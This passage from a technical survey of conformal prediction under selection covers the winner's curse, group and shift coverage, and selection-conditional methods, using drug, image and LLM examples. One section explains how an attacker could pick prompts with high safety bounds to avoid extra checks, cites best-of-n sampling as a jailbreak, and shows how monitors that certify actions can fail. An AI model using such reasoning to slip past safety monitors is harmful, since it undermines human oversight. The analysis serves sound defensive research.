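Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Accepting only changes with a positive measured gain doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. The change passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by 1.53e on average, so it looks like an improvement of about 0.53e.

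This formula also applies when a chemist picks the molecule with the highest predicted potency out of 1,000, in which case κ is 3.24. Suppose each prediction is the true potency plus an independent, normally distributed error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations of the error on either side of the prediction. The true potencies are also normally distributed, and their spread varies between the rows below.

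| Spread of true potencies, relative to the error | Average overstatement for the winner, in error standard deviations | Probability that the winner's 95% interval misses |
|---|---|---|
| None (all molecules equal) | 3.24 | over 99.9% |
| Equal to the error | 2.29 | about 67% |
| Three times the error | 1.02 | about 16% |

In every row, the interval covers 95% of all molecules. Ranking by the prediction favors molecules whose errors are positive, even though the chemist doesn't know which predictions are wrong and isn't looking for errors. This effect is strongest when the real differences between molecules are small.

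If the predictor's errors are unrelated to its predictions, the winner's interval misses 5% of the time, the same as for a molecule picked at random. Smith and Winkler's remedy aims to bring this about. It treats each estimate as noisy evidence, combines it with prior expectations, and ranks the alternatives by the resulting averages. In the example, this moves every prediction toward the average potency by the same proportion. The same molecule wins, but its prediction is no longer too high on average, and a 95% interval around the new prediction contains the true potency 95% of the time at every predicted value. The correction requires knowing how potencies and errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from.

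A model fitted to plenty of data often makes much of this correction by itself, since fitting penalizes predictions that are systematically too high. The correction is least reliable where data are scarce, and a search for extreme values often ends up there. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, past treatments were assigned at random, and the model is fitted and evaluated on separate data. The fitted model is a straight line, so it recommends the most extreme treatment. That treatment's true outcome is zero, so the entire predicted benefit is an error, which can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary linear regression with many variables can behave similarly.

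Real outcomes from new cases can reveal such errors. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the optimizer uses the training data and the inputs of the test cases, but not the test outcomes. Reweighting the test outcomes as if the learned policy had produced them then gives an estimate of the policy's value free of the winner's curse.

The harm from selection therefore depends on the miss rate among high-scoring inputs. As N grows, the winner's miss probability approaches the miss rate at the very top of the ranking, which could be anything from 0 to 100% under the same marginal guarantee.

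### Misses among promising drugs

Jin and Candès (2022) measured this effect in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, using a data set of thousands of molecules tested for activity against HIV, of which only 3% were active. A deep learning model provided the scores. Each molecule's prediction set contained "active" alone, both labels or nothing. A natural way to pick candidates is to take every molecule whose set contains only "active".

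About 80% of the molecules picked this way were inactive at a miscoverage level of 10%, and more than 35% were still inactive at 1%. Marginal coverage, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, was almost exactly right at every level.

Most sets contained both labels and so could not miss. All the misses therefore fell among the few molecules with the "active" label alone. A chemist would choose these molecules because that is the most obvious use of the sets, so no elaborate search was needed to find the misses. At the 10% level, about one set in ten contained only the "active" label, so selecting these molecules gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. The general bound then allows a miss rate of up to 10 × 10% = 100%, and the observed 80% is not far below it.

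Jin and Candès also tried the α/N correction, dividing the miscoverage level by the number of molecules under consideration. This controls the error but finds far fewer active molecules than their own method, which calibrates the selection itself. They could test the correction only on subsets of 1,000 molecules, because with more molecules α/N would have been too small for their calibration data to resolve.

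### Misses among sketched objects

Vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text descriptions, show how completely a small group can fail. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP model families. They calibrated prediction sets to a 90% coverage target on 25,000 photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects, then applied the same thresholds to sketches of those objects.

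Overall coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three families, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. If true coverage were 90% in every class, almost no class would fall below 70% with 50 sketches per class. Coverage was uneven even without the change to sketches. On new photographs, the worst class had coverage of about 20%.

Raising the coverage target to 99.9% lifted coverage of CLIP's worst class only to 31%, with sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average. Even without distribution shift, a class that makes up 0.1% of the images can go entirely uncovered at that target.

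Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage within each class would protect against any change in how common the classes are, but that the sets are very large unless each class has many calibration examples. Sharma and Dutta calibrated each class separately on photographs. This raised coverage for the worst class to 52–55% on new photographs, but hardly changed the share of classes with coverage below 70% on sketches.

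These results show that large failures exist, but not that a search would find them, since nobody selected the classes to make the sets fail. A developer with only photographs also could not have listed in advance which classes would fail, because coverage, accuracy and confidence on the photographs had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with a class's coverage on sketches. Accuracy on the sketches had a correlation of about 0.7, but measuring it requires labelled sketches.

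An optimizer can find misses without such a list if its score favors images that the model misclassifies. The sets contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the model's first guess was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. A search for images that the model confidently assigns to a particular class could collect many of the wrong guesses, though the study didn't test this.

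### Safety bounds when someone chooses the prompts

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) apply conformal methods to the safety of language models. For each prompt, their method gives a lower bound on how many responses it takes a model to produce an unsafe one, such as a toxic response. A bound of 200 means that the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the 200th. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 with a data set of prompts designed to study toxicity.

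The bound is guaranteed to be correct for at least a fraction 1−α of future prompts, minus a margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the calibration data, for any language model and any distribution of prompts. It is useful because unsafe responses can be so rare that directly testing a single prompt would almost never find one. But the fraction is an average over prompts, and the proof requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

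Suppose α = 10% and someone draws 50 prompts from that distribution, then uses the one that scores highest on some criterion. If prompts with incorrect bounds score highest, the bound for the chosen prompt is wrong with probability up to 99.5%, ignoring the margin.

A search could select prompts by the bound itself. Davidov and colleagues suggest stronger safety checks for prompts with low bounds, which gives anyone who wants to avoid the checks a reason to look for prompts with high bounds. A bound of 1 is always correct because the first unsafe response can't come before the first response, so all errors occur at higher bounds. If 80% of prompts had a bound of 1, the bounds for the other 20% could be wrong half the time without violating the 90% guarantee.

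The method allows for some adversarial behavior. Successive responses to a prompt may depend on each other in any way, so the calibration runs can include a jailbreak attack, in which an attacker keeps rewriting a prompt until the model gives an unsafe response. The guarantee then covers the same attack on new starting prompts, provided those prompts are drawn at random from the original distribution.

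If an attacker picks from N random draws from the calibration source, the error is at most Nα plus N times the margin. Beirami and colleagues cite work in which best-of-n sampling is an effective jailbreak method. Neither the guarantee nor the Nα bound applies to an attacker who writes the starting prompt, because that attacker isn't limited to draws from the calibration source.

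## Coverage over a restricted class of groups or shifts

The hardness result for groups above a minimum size relies on groups that nobody could identify in advance. A developer can instead list groups before calibrating and promise coverage only for those. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, because each can have its own threshold. But the groups on a useful list usually overlap. A 22-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three groups, and each may need a different threshold.

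### The largest threshold that applies

Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by giving each patient the largest threshold among the listed groups that include them. Suppose the calibrated thresholds are 8.7 mmHg for everyone, 9 for women, 11 for people with diabetes and 14 for the under-25s. The 22-year-old then gets an interval that extends 14 mmHg on either side of her prediction.

With n calibration examples and a smallest protected probability δ, the method works as follows.

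1. Keep each listed group that contains slightly fewer than δn calibration examples or more. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the cutoff is 865.
2. Compute a conformal threshold for each of these groups from its own members, at miscoverage level α − 1/n.
3. For a new input, use the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. The group "everyone" is always on the list, so at least one threshold applies.

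Theorem 3 of their paper guarantees coverage of at least 1−α within every listed group of probability δ or more. A group's own threshold covers its members by the usual ranking argument, and step 3 never uses a smaller threshold. A group of probability δ could miss the cutoff in step 1, but the chance of this is at most 1/n, and the lower miscoverage level in step 2 compensates for it.

When the list of groups is long, almost every patient belongs to some group with large errors, so almost everyone gets a wide interval. Gibbs and colleagues note that the method's coverage can be far above the target and that finding the largest threshold can be computationally infeasible.

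### How rich the list can be

The list can be infinite, for instance all possible age ranges. The relevant measure of its size is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of groups shatters a set of inputs if, for every subset of those inputs, some group contains that subset and none of the other inputs in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Age ranges shatter a pair of patients aged 20 and 40, because some range contains neither patient, some only the first, some only the second, and some both. They can't shatter any three patients, because a range that contains the youngest and the oldest also contains the one in between. The VC dimension of age ranges is therefore 2. If each patient has d measurements and a group consists of everyone within some distance of some point, the VC dimension is d + 1.

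Theorem 4 shows that if the class of groups shatters almost every set of 2n + 2 inputs, where n is the total number of labelled examples, then the lower bound on expected length is the same as for coverage in all groups of probability δ. The proof for all groups used a long list of ordinary and extreme cases, and a group containing exactly the extreme ones. A class that shatters the list contains such a group, so the same argument applies.

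The figure 2n + 2 applies to methods whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, as conformal guarantees do. For guarantees that hold only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues could prove the result only when the dimension is much larger than n².

Theorem 5 covers the favourable case, in which the VC dimension is well below δn/log²n, where n now counts only calibration examples. The largest-threshold intervals are then close to those that the same construction would give if the true distribution were known. Those intervals are close to the shortest valid ones if the model is accurate and its errors are symmetric and equally spread for all inputs.

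For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, δn/log²n is about 12, well above the VC dimension of age ranges. Modern image models often represent an image by about 2,000 numbers. With 2,048 numbers, groups of nearby images have a VC dimension of 2,049. Theorem 4 then rules out any gain with 1,023 or fewer labelled examples, while δn/log²n doesn't even reach 2,049 until n is about 5 million. The theorems leave the wide range between these sample sizes unresolved.

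### A threshold fitted to a class of shifts

Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a function of the input, and they protect against a class of covariate shifts instead of a list of groups. The developer chooses d features of the input, φ₁ to φ_d, and the threshold is a weighted sum of them:

g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).

The method fits the weights by quantile regression. The loss adds 1−α for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which a score falls below it. At α = 0.05, a unit above the threshold adds 19 times as much loss as a unit below it, so the constant threshold that minimizes the loss leaves about one score in twenty above it. With a constant as the only feature, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

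To decide whether a candidate outcome y belongs in the set for a new input, the method adds the input and y's score to the calibration data and refits g. It includes y if that score is at most the new threshold. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids refitting for every y.

The guarantee follows from the fit. Let f be any weighted sum of the same features. At the best fit, moving g slightly in the direction of f cannot lower the loss. If no score lies exactly on the threshold, this means that

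Σ f(Xᵢ) × (1{example i is covered} − (1−α)) = 0,

where the sum includes the new example. Coverage weighted by f is therefore exactly 1−α across the n + 1 examples. The new example is exchangeable with the others, so the same holds for it on average. Scores that lie exactly on the threshold count as covered, which can only raise coverage. The result is coverage of at least 1−α under every covariate shift whose likelihood ratio is proportional to a non-negative f in the class.

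Suppose the clinic uses two features, a constant and an indicator for patients under 25. The class then includes every change in the share of young patients, including the earlier rise from 4% to 40%, and the clinic doesn't need to know the new share. If it adds age itself as a feature, the class also includes shifts whose likelihood ratio rises or falls linearly with age.

If scores vary continuously, coverage exceeds the target by at most dR/(n+1), where d is the number of features, n is the number of calibration examples, and R is the largest likelihood ratio of the shift. With 20 groups as features and 10,000 calibration examples, the bound is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population. For a group of 1% it is 20 points, so at α = 0.05 it allows sets that always cover. A randomized version of the method has coverage of exactly 1−α. When there are more features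 than calibration examples, the regression can pass through every point, and the method outputs the trivial set.

For richer classes, such as all smooth reweightings, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps g from fitting every point. Coverage under a given shift may then fall below 1−α, but the method also estimates that coverage. In a simulation with two bell-shaped shifts, the estimates closely matched the actual coverage. A developer who can write down a likely shift can estimate the coverage under it before relying on the sets.

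### Shifts chosen after calibration

This guarantee holds for each shift separately, on average over calibration sets. An optimizer that has seen the calibration data could pick whichever shift in the class happens to have poor coverage for that particular sample. Duchi proves a result that also applies in this case. He fits the threshold function once, without the new example, and shows that with high probability over the calibration data, coverage is close to 1−α under all shifts in the class at the same time. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the shortfall is at most

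√(αRd log n / n).

The number of calibration examples must therefore grow in proportion to the largest likelihood ratio to keep the shortfall fixed. Duchi cites a lower bound showing that no method of this kind can do much better if its coverage must be neither far below nor far above the target. It is an open question whether a method can avoid the shortfall if its coverage may exceed the target.

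A developer can compensate by aiming for higher coverage. If the shortfall is 2 percentage points and errors are normal, aiming for 97% instead of 95% widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.17 standard deviations on either side. The interval must widen much more when d is large relative to n, and Duchi notes that it is unclear how to estimate the right correction from the data.

Duchi also tested both methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 10 random combinations of image features and 10,000 calibration images. For each combination, he measured coverage among the 20% of test images with the highest values and the 20% with the lowest. Coverage stayed near the 90% target with both methods but varied much more with a single threshold. Fitting once was roughly 8,000 times faster than the method of Gibbs and colleagues, but gave overall coverage slightly below the target.

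### Limiting how much miss rates vary

Lee and Ren treat the miss rate as a function of the input and bound its L^k norm, which is the k-th root of the average of its k-th power. This norm lies between the average miss rate, which marginal coverage bounds, and the maximum, which conditional coverage bounds. If the norm is below α, the fraction of inputs with a miss rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)^k. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, this bound is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

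Estimating the average square of a miss rate requires two outcomes at the same input, which continuous data don't provide. Lee and Ren therefore bound a smoothed miss rate, averaged over a neighbourhood of the input. For k = 2, they split the calibration data into pairs and assign each pair a random neighbourhood. The probability that two independent draws from a neighbourhood both miss is the square of that neighbourhood's miss rate. The method raises the threshold until the weighted share of pairs in which both examples miss is at most α², with a small correction for the finite sample.

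The number of examples required rises quickly with k, because the method needs at least about 1/α^k groups of k examples to output anything but the trivial set. At α = 0.1, the minimum is about 200 examples for k = 2 and 500,000 for k = 5. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2.

The sets also become wider when outcomes are harder to predict at some inputs than at others. In one of Lee and Ren's simulations, with α = 0.2, the standard deviation of the outcome is five times as large on a fifth of the inputs. Suppose the average outcome at each input is known and the method could bound the unsmoothed miss rate. Marginal coverage then requires a half-width of 1.81 times the outcome's standard deviation at the easy inputs, and leaves a miss rate of 72% on the hard inputs. The L² bound requires a half-width of 3.80 in the same units and still allows a miss rate of 45% on the hard inputs. When Lee and Ren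 used a score that accounted for the varying noise, their method's sets were similar to those of ordinary split conformal prediction.

An L^k bound on unsmoothed miss rates would also limit an optimizer with likelihood ratios of at most R. By Hölder's inequality, it could raise the miss probability to at most α × R^(1/k). For R = 100, this limit is 100α under marginal coverage (k = 1) and 10α for k = 2. The bound on smoothed miss rates gives the same protection only if the optimizer chooses a neighbourhood and then draws from it at random. A search that picks the worst input within a neighbourhood can exceed the limit.

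### Language models: finding a correct answer

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the method of Gibbs and colleagues to answers from a language model. Llama 3 8B writes several answers to each question, and a separate verifier model scores them. The prediction set contains the answers whose scores pass a threshold, and it covers if at least one of them is correct.

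A single threshold tends to fail on hard questions, so Ye and colleagues let the threshold depend on estimated difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the features are a constant, the verifier's average loss over five answers, and that average squared. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they divide questions into two groups using the verifier's loss and how much the sampled answers disagree.

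| Task and target | Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in worst group | Average answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 95% | Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | Fitted threshold, full set | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| | Fitted threshold, shortened set | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| | Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA, 75% | Single threshold | 74.9% | 56.7% | 1.08 |
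| | Fitted threshold, full set | 75.3% | 74.6% | 1.32 |
| | Fitted threshold, shortened set | 72.7% | 65.2% | 1.03 |
| | Top-ranked answer only | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |

The full-set version also lowers α slightly to allow for an unlucky calibration sample. The shortened version drops every answer sampled after the best-scoring one, which can remove correct answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

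On TriviaQA, the test groups are the same two groups that the threshold was fitted to, and the full sets almost reach the target in both. This requires 22% more answers than a single threshold does. On GSM8K, the test groups are five bands of difficulty. An indicator for one band is not a quadratic function of the average loss, so the class doesn't include it, and coverage in the worst band stays about 6 points below the target. No threshold can help with a question when all five answers are wrong, which may explain part of the gap. The verifier also ranks these answers so well that its top choice alone does nearly as well in the worst band.

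*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern across topics. A single threshold and an adaptive one both reached the target overall when calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks together, but only the adaptive one came close to it within each topic.

### When the optimizer's shift is in the class

The method of Gibbs and colleagues protects against an optimizer if the class contains its likelihood ratio. For the best of N random draws, the ratio is N × F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the source's inputs that score lower than the given input. A developer who doesn't know whether N will be 10, 100 or 1,000 can use four features: a constant, F⁹, F⁹⁹ and F⁹⁹⁹. Coverage of at least 1−α then holds for the selected input in all three cases, provided the scoring rule is fixed before calibration and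 selection uses only the scores. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate F.

Restricting the class of groups or shifts can make the sets much narrower. If errors are normal with the same spread for all inputs, the ideal half-width stays at 1.96 standard deviations for N = 1,000, compared with 4.06 to protect every group of one in a thousand. If errors are larger at high scores, the threshold can rise there without widening the other sets.

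The amount of data required hardly changes. At α = 0.05, the prediction set for a new input can exclude an outcome only if, under every shift in the class, the calibration examples together have at least 19 times the new input's weight. For the highest-scoring inputs, this takes about 19N calibration examples, or 19,000 for N = 1,000.

A search over a rich input space can produce far more shifts than any class small enough to calibrate. Suppose a plan consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, and the calibration plans make each choice by a fair coin flip. A constant and one feature per choice give 31 features. No shift in the class they define can more than double the probability of any plan. Each plan has an opposite that reverses all 30 choices, and the average weight of the two always equals the average over all plans, so neither can have more than twice that average. An optimizer that always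 chooses the same plan multiplies that plan's probability by 2³⁰, about a billion.

Adding a feature for every pair of choices brings the total to 466 features, but the class still doesn't include that shift. Including the shift to every possible plan takes about a billion features, and the sets are trivial unless there are at least as many calibration examples as features. If inputs vary continuously and the optimizer always picks the same one, the likelihood ratio is infinite and no class of ordinary functions contains it.

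*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the relevant class of shifts is typically unknown in practice. When an optimizer causes the shift, the developer often knows at least the score it maximizes and can include that score as a feature. If the optimizer changes the probability of inputs only according to their scores, the likelihood ratio is a function of the score alone, however complex the inputs are. A few score bands or powers of the score may then approximate the ratio well. Ye and colleagues take a step in this direction by using the verifier's average loss, although they didn't test an optimizer that selects questions by that loss.

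Many searches can be much more likely to select one molecule than another with the same score. For example, a program that improves a molecule step by step reaches only the high-scoring molecules near its starting points. Suppose 5% of the molecules with a certain score belong to a family whose prediction sets never contain the true value, while the sets for the rest always do. Coverage at that score is 95%, as promised, but if the search reaches only that family, coverage among the molecules it selects at that score is zero.

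The score must also stay the same after calibration, which rules out ranking inputs by the lower end of their prediction intervals. A successful search may find scores higher than any the calibration source produces. The fitted threshold is only an extrapolation at those scores, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

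## Coverage for the candidate picked from a fixed pool

To fit a threshold to a class of shifts, a developer has to describe those shifts before calibrating. If the optimizer picks from a fixed pool of candidates, the developer can instead let it choose first and then calibrate for that choice. The goal is selection-conditional coverage, which means that the prediction set contains the truth with probability at least 1−α given that the case in question was the one selected:

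P(Y_j ∈ C(X_j) | the rule selects candidate j) ≥ 1−α.

Coverage for selected cases is easy to achieve when each case is selected or rejected on its own. Suppose a chemist follows up every molecule with a predicted potency of at least 8. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that calibrating only on molecules whose predicted potency also reaches 8 gives the desired coverage, because the new molecule and the calibration molecules have then passed the same test. The solution is less obvious when the chemist follows up only the best of a hundred candidates, because whether a molecule is selected then depends on the other candidates, and the calibration molecules were not selected from such a pool.

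### Swapping calibration cases with the winner

Jin and Ren's method, Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference (JOMI), puts each calibration case in the winner's place and checks whether it would also have been selected.

1. Run the selection rule on the pool. Suppose it selects candidate j.
2. Take a calibration case, swap it with candidate j, and run the rule again.
3. Keep the calibration case if the rule selects it in its new place. Repeat this for every calibration case. The cases kept form the reference set.
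4. Apply the usual conformal rule to the reference set alone.

Suppose the pool has four molecules with predicted potencies of 9.1, 8.4, 7.9 and 6.0, and the chemist picks the one with the highest prediction. A calibration molecule predicted at 8.6 would have ranked above the other three, so the method adds it to the reference set. The method discards a calibration molecule predicted at 8.2 because it would have ranked below the 8.4 molecule.

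If the rule also uses the outcomes of the calibration cases, the swap in step 2 requires candidate j's outcome, which is still unknown. The method then tries every possible outcome y, builds a reference set for each, and includes y in the prediction set if its score is at most the resulting threshold. Jin and Ren give shortcuts for several common rules.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem guarantees selection-conditional coverage of at least 1−α if the selected candidate is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the inputs of the other candidates, and the selection rule ignores the order of the calibration data. The predictive model is trained on separate data. When scores never tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(r+1), where r is the size of the reference set. A randomized version of the method has coverage of exactly 1−α.

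To prove this, we combine the winner with the n calibration cases and disregard which of these n+1 cases was in the pool. By exchangeability, each is equally likely to have been there. We then place each case in the pool in turn, with the others as calibration data, and run the rule. Suppose 20 of them would win. These are the same 20 whichever case was really in the pool, because the rule does not depend on the order of the calibration data. Knowing that the pool's candidate won therefore narrows the possibilities to these 20, which remain equally likely. The winner's score is thus equally likely to have any rank among the 20, and the other 19 cases form the reference set. The ordinary conformal argument completes the proof.

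The theorem makes no assumption about how the selection relates to the predictor's errors. Even if a rule strongly favors molecules whose potency the model overestimates, the calibration molecules that would have won tend to be overestimated too. In the earlier example of 1,000 molecules whose true potencies vary as much as the prediction errors, the winner's 95% interval missed about 67% of the time. With plenty of calibration data, JOMI would widen that interval from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard deviations of the error on either side. The interval would still be centred on the inflated prediction, so it would extend as far above the prediction as below it, even though nearly all the winner's errors are overestimates. A score that treats overestimates and underestimates differently could avoid this.

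The selection rule can be any program the developer can rerun, including an approximate solver for a budget problem. A randomized program also qualifies if its random choices stay fixed during the swaps. With 1,000 calibration cases, a search that takes a minute needs almost 17 hours of reruns for each winner unless there is a shortcut. Dividing α by the number of candidates requires no reruns and no knowledge of the rule.

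### How many candidates the calibration data support

When the optimizer picks the highest-scoring of m candidates, no reruns are necessary. The reference set is the calibration cases that score above the runner-up, because those are exactly the ones that would have won. Proposition 4 of Jin and Ren states this for the general case of picking the top K. The figures below follow from that proposition but are not in their paper.

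Compare one calibration case with the m candidates. If scores never tie, it is equally likely to have any rank among these m+1 cases, and it beats the runner-up if it ranks first or second. The probability of this is 2/(m+1), so the expected size of the reference set is

2n/(m+1).

At α = 0.05, a non-trivial set requires at least 19 reference cases. With n = 1,000 and a pool of about 104 candidates, the expected number of reference cases is 19, but the actual number varies from pool to pool and reaches 19 less than half the time.

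| Candidates (m) | Expected size of reference set (n = 1,000) | Probability of a non-trivial set at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 182 | 98% |
| 28 | 69 | 90% |
| 50 | 39 | 75% |
| 104 | 19 | 42% |
| 500 | 4 | under 1% |

The trivial sets do not violate the guarantee, but they give the chemist no information about the winner.

With the same 1,000 calibration cases, dividing α by the number of candidates always gives a finite interval for pools of up to 50 candidates, but not for larger ones. At 50, the half-width is the largest of the 1,000 errors, typically about 3.4 standard deviations if errors are normal and unrelated to the score. JOMI gives a trivial set for a quarter of pools of 50. For the rest, its median half-width is about 2.1 standard deviations.

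Stronger selection therefore requires more calibration data. Doubling the number of candidates roughly halves the reference set, and keeping its expected size at 19 takes about 9.5 labelled cases per candidate. A search through a million candidates would need about 9.5 million labelled cases.

This requirement assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. If the chemist can choose which molecules to test, the same ranking argument needs fewer measurements. The chemist draws 19 extra pools of the same size, runs the same selection on each, and measures the potency of the 19 selected molecules. These are exchangeable with the molecule selected from the new pool, so they can serve as calibration data. For pools of 104 candidates, this takes 1,976 extra molecules but only 19 measurements. It works only if the selection rule doesn't use the measurements.

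Several rounds of selection also count as one large selection. Suppose a chemist searches ten pools of 100 molecules and follows up only the best of the ten winners. The final choice is the best of 1,000, so with 1,000 calibration cases the expected size of the reference set is two. Calibrating as if the pool had 100 molecules would yield a much larger reference set, but the theorem would not apply.

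### Experiments on drugs and hospital stays

Jin and Ren tested JOMI on the HIV data in which most of the apparently promising molecules turned out to be inactive. They used a fifth of the 41,127 molecules for training, split the rest evenly into calibration and test data, and selected between 20 and 15,000 test molecules with the highest or lowest predicted activity. They also tested it on predictions of how strongly drugs bind to target proteins and how long patients stay in intensive care. The intensive care experiment used hospital records, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

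| Task | Selected cases | Coverage of standard sets | JOMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV activity | Lowest predictions | Below target | At or above target |
| HIV activity | Highest predictions | Above target | At or above target |
| Drug–target binding | Highest predictions | Below target | Close to target, with longer intervals |
| Drug–target binding | Lowest predictions | Above target | Close to target, with shorter intervals |
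| Drug–target binding | Best total within a budget | Below target | On target, with longer intervals |
| Intensive-care stay | Optimized within a budget | Below target | On target, with longer intervals |
| Intensive-care stay | Standard interval at most 5 days long | Below target | On target, with longer intervals |

The HIV rows use a score that adds up the estimated probabilities of the labels. With a simpler score, based only on the estimated probability of the label being scored, the pattern reversed, and the standard sets covered the true label too rarely among molecules with the highest predictions. Depending on the score, the standard sets can be overconfident or too cautious on the same data with the same selection rule.

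The most extreme failure occurred at a deliberately low coverage target of 20%. For the molecules with the lowest predictions, the standard method output only empty sets, which never contain the true value. Overall coverage still met the target because the method covered other molecules far more often than necessary. JOMI restored the target coverage for the selected molecules.

In the last row of the table, the selection depends on the prediction sets. Some systems select this way in practice, acting on their own when a set is small and asking a human when it is large. JOMI protects against such a rule, but conditional coverage doesn't, as the earlier example of a monitor that certifies actions at random showed. Swapping one patient moves the threshold of the standard intervals by at most one rank, so the reference set consists almost entirely of calibration patients whose own intervals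 would have been short enough. The new intervals are then valid for patients whose first interval was at most 5 days long. If a hospital then discarded patients whose new intervals were too long, it would be selecting again and would have to include that step in the rule.

### The false coverage rate

Many methods for selected cases control a different quantity, the false coverage rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli introduced in 2005. It is the expected fraction of selected cases whose sets miss the true value, counted as zero if nothing is selected. If a chemist follows up 40 molecules and 3 of their intervals miss, the fraction for that round is 7.5%, and the false coverage rate is the average of this fraction over many rounds.

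The false coverage rate counts an empty selection as zero, which makes it nearly meaningless when there is only one test case. Jin and Ren point out that it then equals the probability that the rule selects the case and the case's prediction set misses the true outcome. This probability is at most α for any method with marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. Suppose a monitor reviews one action at a time, certifies 4% of actions and is wrong about every one it certifies. Its false coverage rate is 4%, which satisfies a 5% limit, but its selection-conditional coverage is zero.

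Selection-conditional coverage doesn't always limit the false coverage rate either. Jin and Ren construct an example with two test cases and α = 0.1. In 82% of rounds, the rule selects both cases and gives them trivial sets, which always contain the true outcome. In the other 18%, it selects one case at random and gives it an empty set. Each case has 90% coverage when selected, but the false coverage rate is 18%, because the only selected case in each of those rounds is missed, which makes the fraction of misses 100%.

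The two criteria agree when the rule always selects exactly one candidate. The false coverage rate is then the probability that that candidate's prediction set does not contain the true outcome. The distinction matters when the number of selected candidates varies, especially when the rule may select none.

### Reporting only informative sets

A user may want prediction sets only when they are informative, for example when they contain at most three labels or exclude "healthy". Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, decide jointly which cases to report and which set to give each one. For every allowed set, their method computes the value

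w × p + μ × (p − (1−α)),

where p is the model's estimated probability that the set contains the truth, w is a weight such as one divided by the number of labels, and μ ≥ 0 is a penalty for unreliable sets. It picks the set with the highest value and reports it if that value is positive.

In one example, α = 0.1, sets may contain one or two labels, and the three possible labels have estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When μ is below 1/3, the method reports only the first label. Between 1/3 and 4 it reports the first two, and at 4 or above it reports nothing, because the first two labels have a combined probability of only 0.8. If the probabilities are instead 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the method reports a set at every value of μ, because the first two labels have a combined probability of 0.95.

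The method uses the calibration data to choose the smallest μ at which the estimated fraction of misses among reported sets is at most α. Because this step uses real outcomes, the false coverage rate stays below α even if the model's probabilities are poor. The proof requires independent draws from one distribution and sets that only grow as μ rises. The second condition holds for common choices such as a limit on the number of labels.

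If a monitor may only report "safe", the method reduces to a cutoff on the estimated probability that an action is safe. Suppose that 9 of 1,000 calibration actions are unsafe but score above some cutoff, and that 300 of 1,000 new actions also score above it. The estimated fraction of certified actions that are unsafe is (10/1,001)/(300/1,000), or 3.3%, which is acceptable at α = 0.05. The monitor can therefore certify at least 30% of the new actions. Under distribution-free conditional coverage, its probability of certifying an action that never repeats would be at most 5%. The monitor can certify more here because the 5% error limit applies on average over certified actions, not to each action separately.

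In simulations with ten classes and α = 0.05, the false coverage rate of the new method was close to 5% in many settings and never above it. Simply reporting the informative sets from standard conformal prediction gave a rate above 5% across a broad range of settings. Two earlier methods with the same guarantee reported substantially fewer correct and precise sets than the new method, especially when a set counted as informative only if it excluded the most common class.

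Solomon and colleagues also give a version for cases that arrive one at a time. They prove that, for each future case, the probability of reporting a set that misses is at most α, which is the weak single-case guarantee described above. Their proof that the miss rate among reported cases is also at most α requires further assumptions and holds only in the limit of large samples.

### Choices that depend on the order of the data

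Searches often proceed step by step. A laboratory might test one molecule a day, add each result to its labelled data, and consider another molecule only if recent results were good. The selection rule then depends on the order of the data, which JOMI doesn't allow. Swapping today's molecule with one from last week would change the history that led to today's decision.

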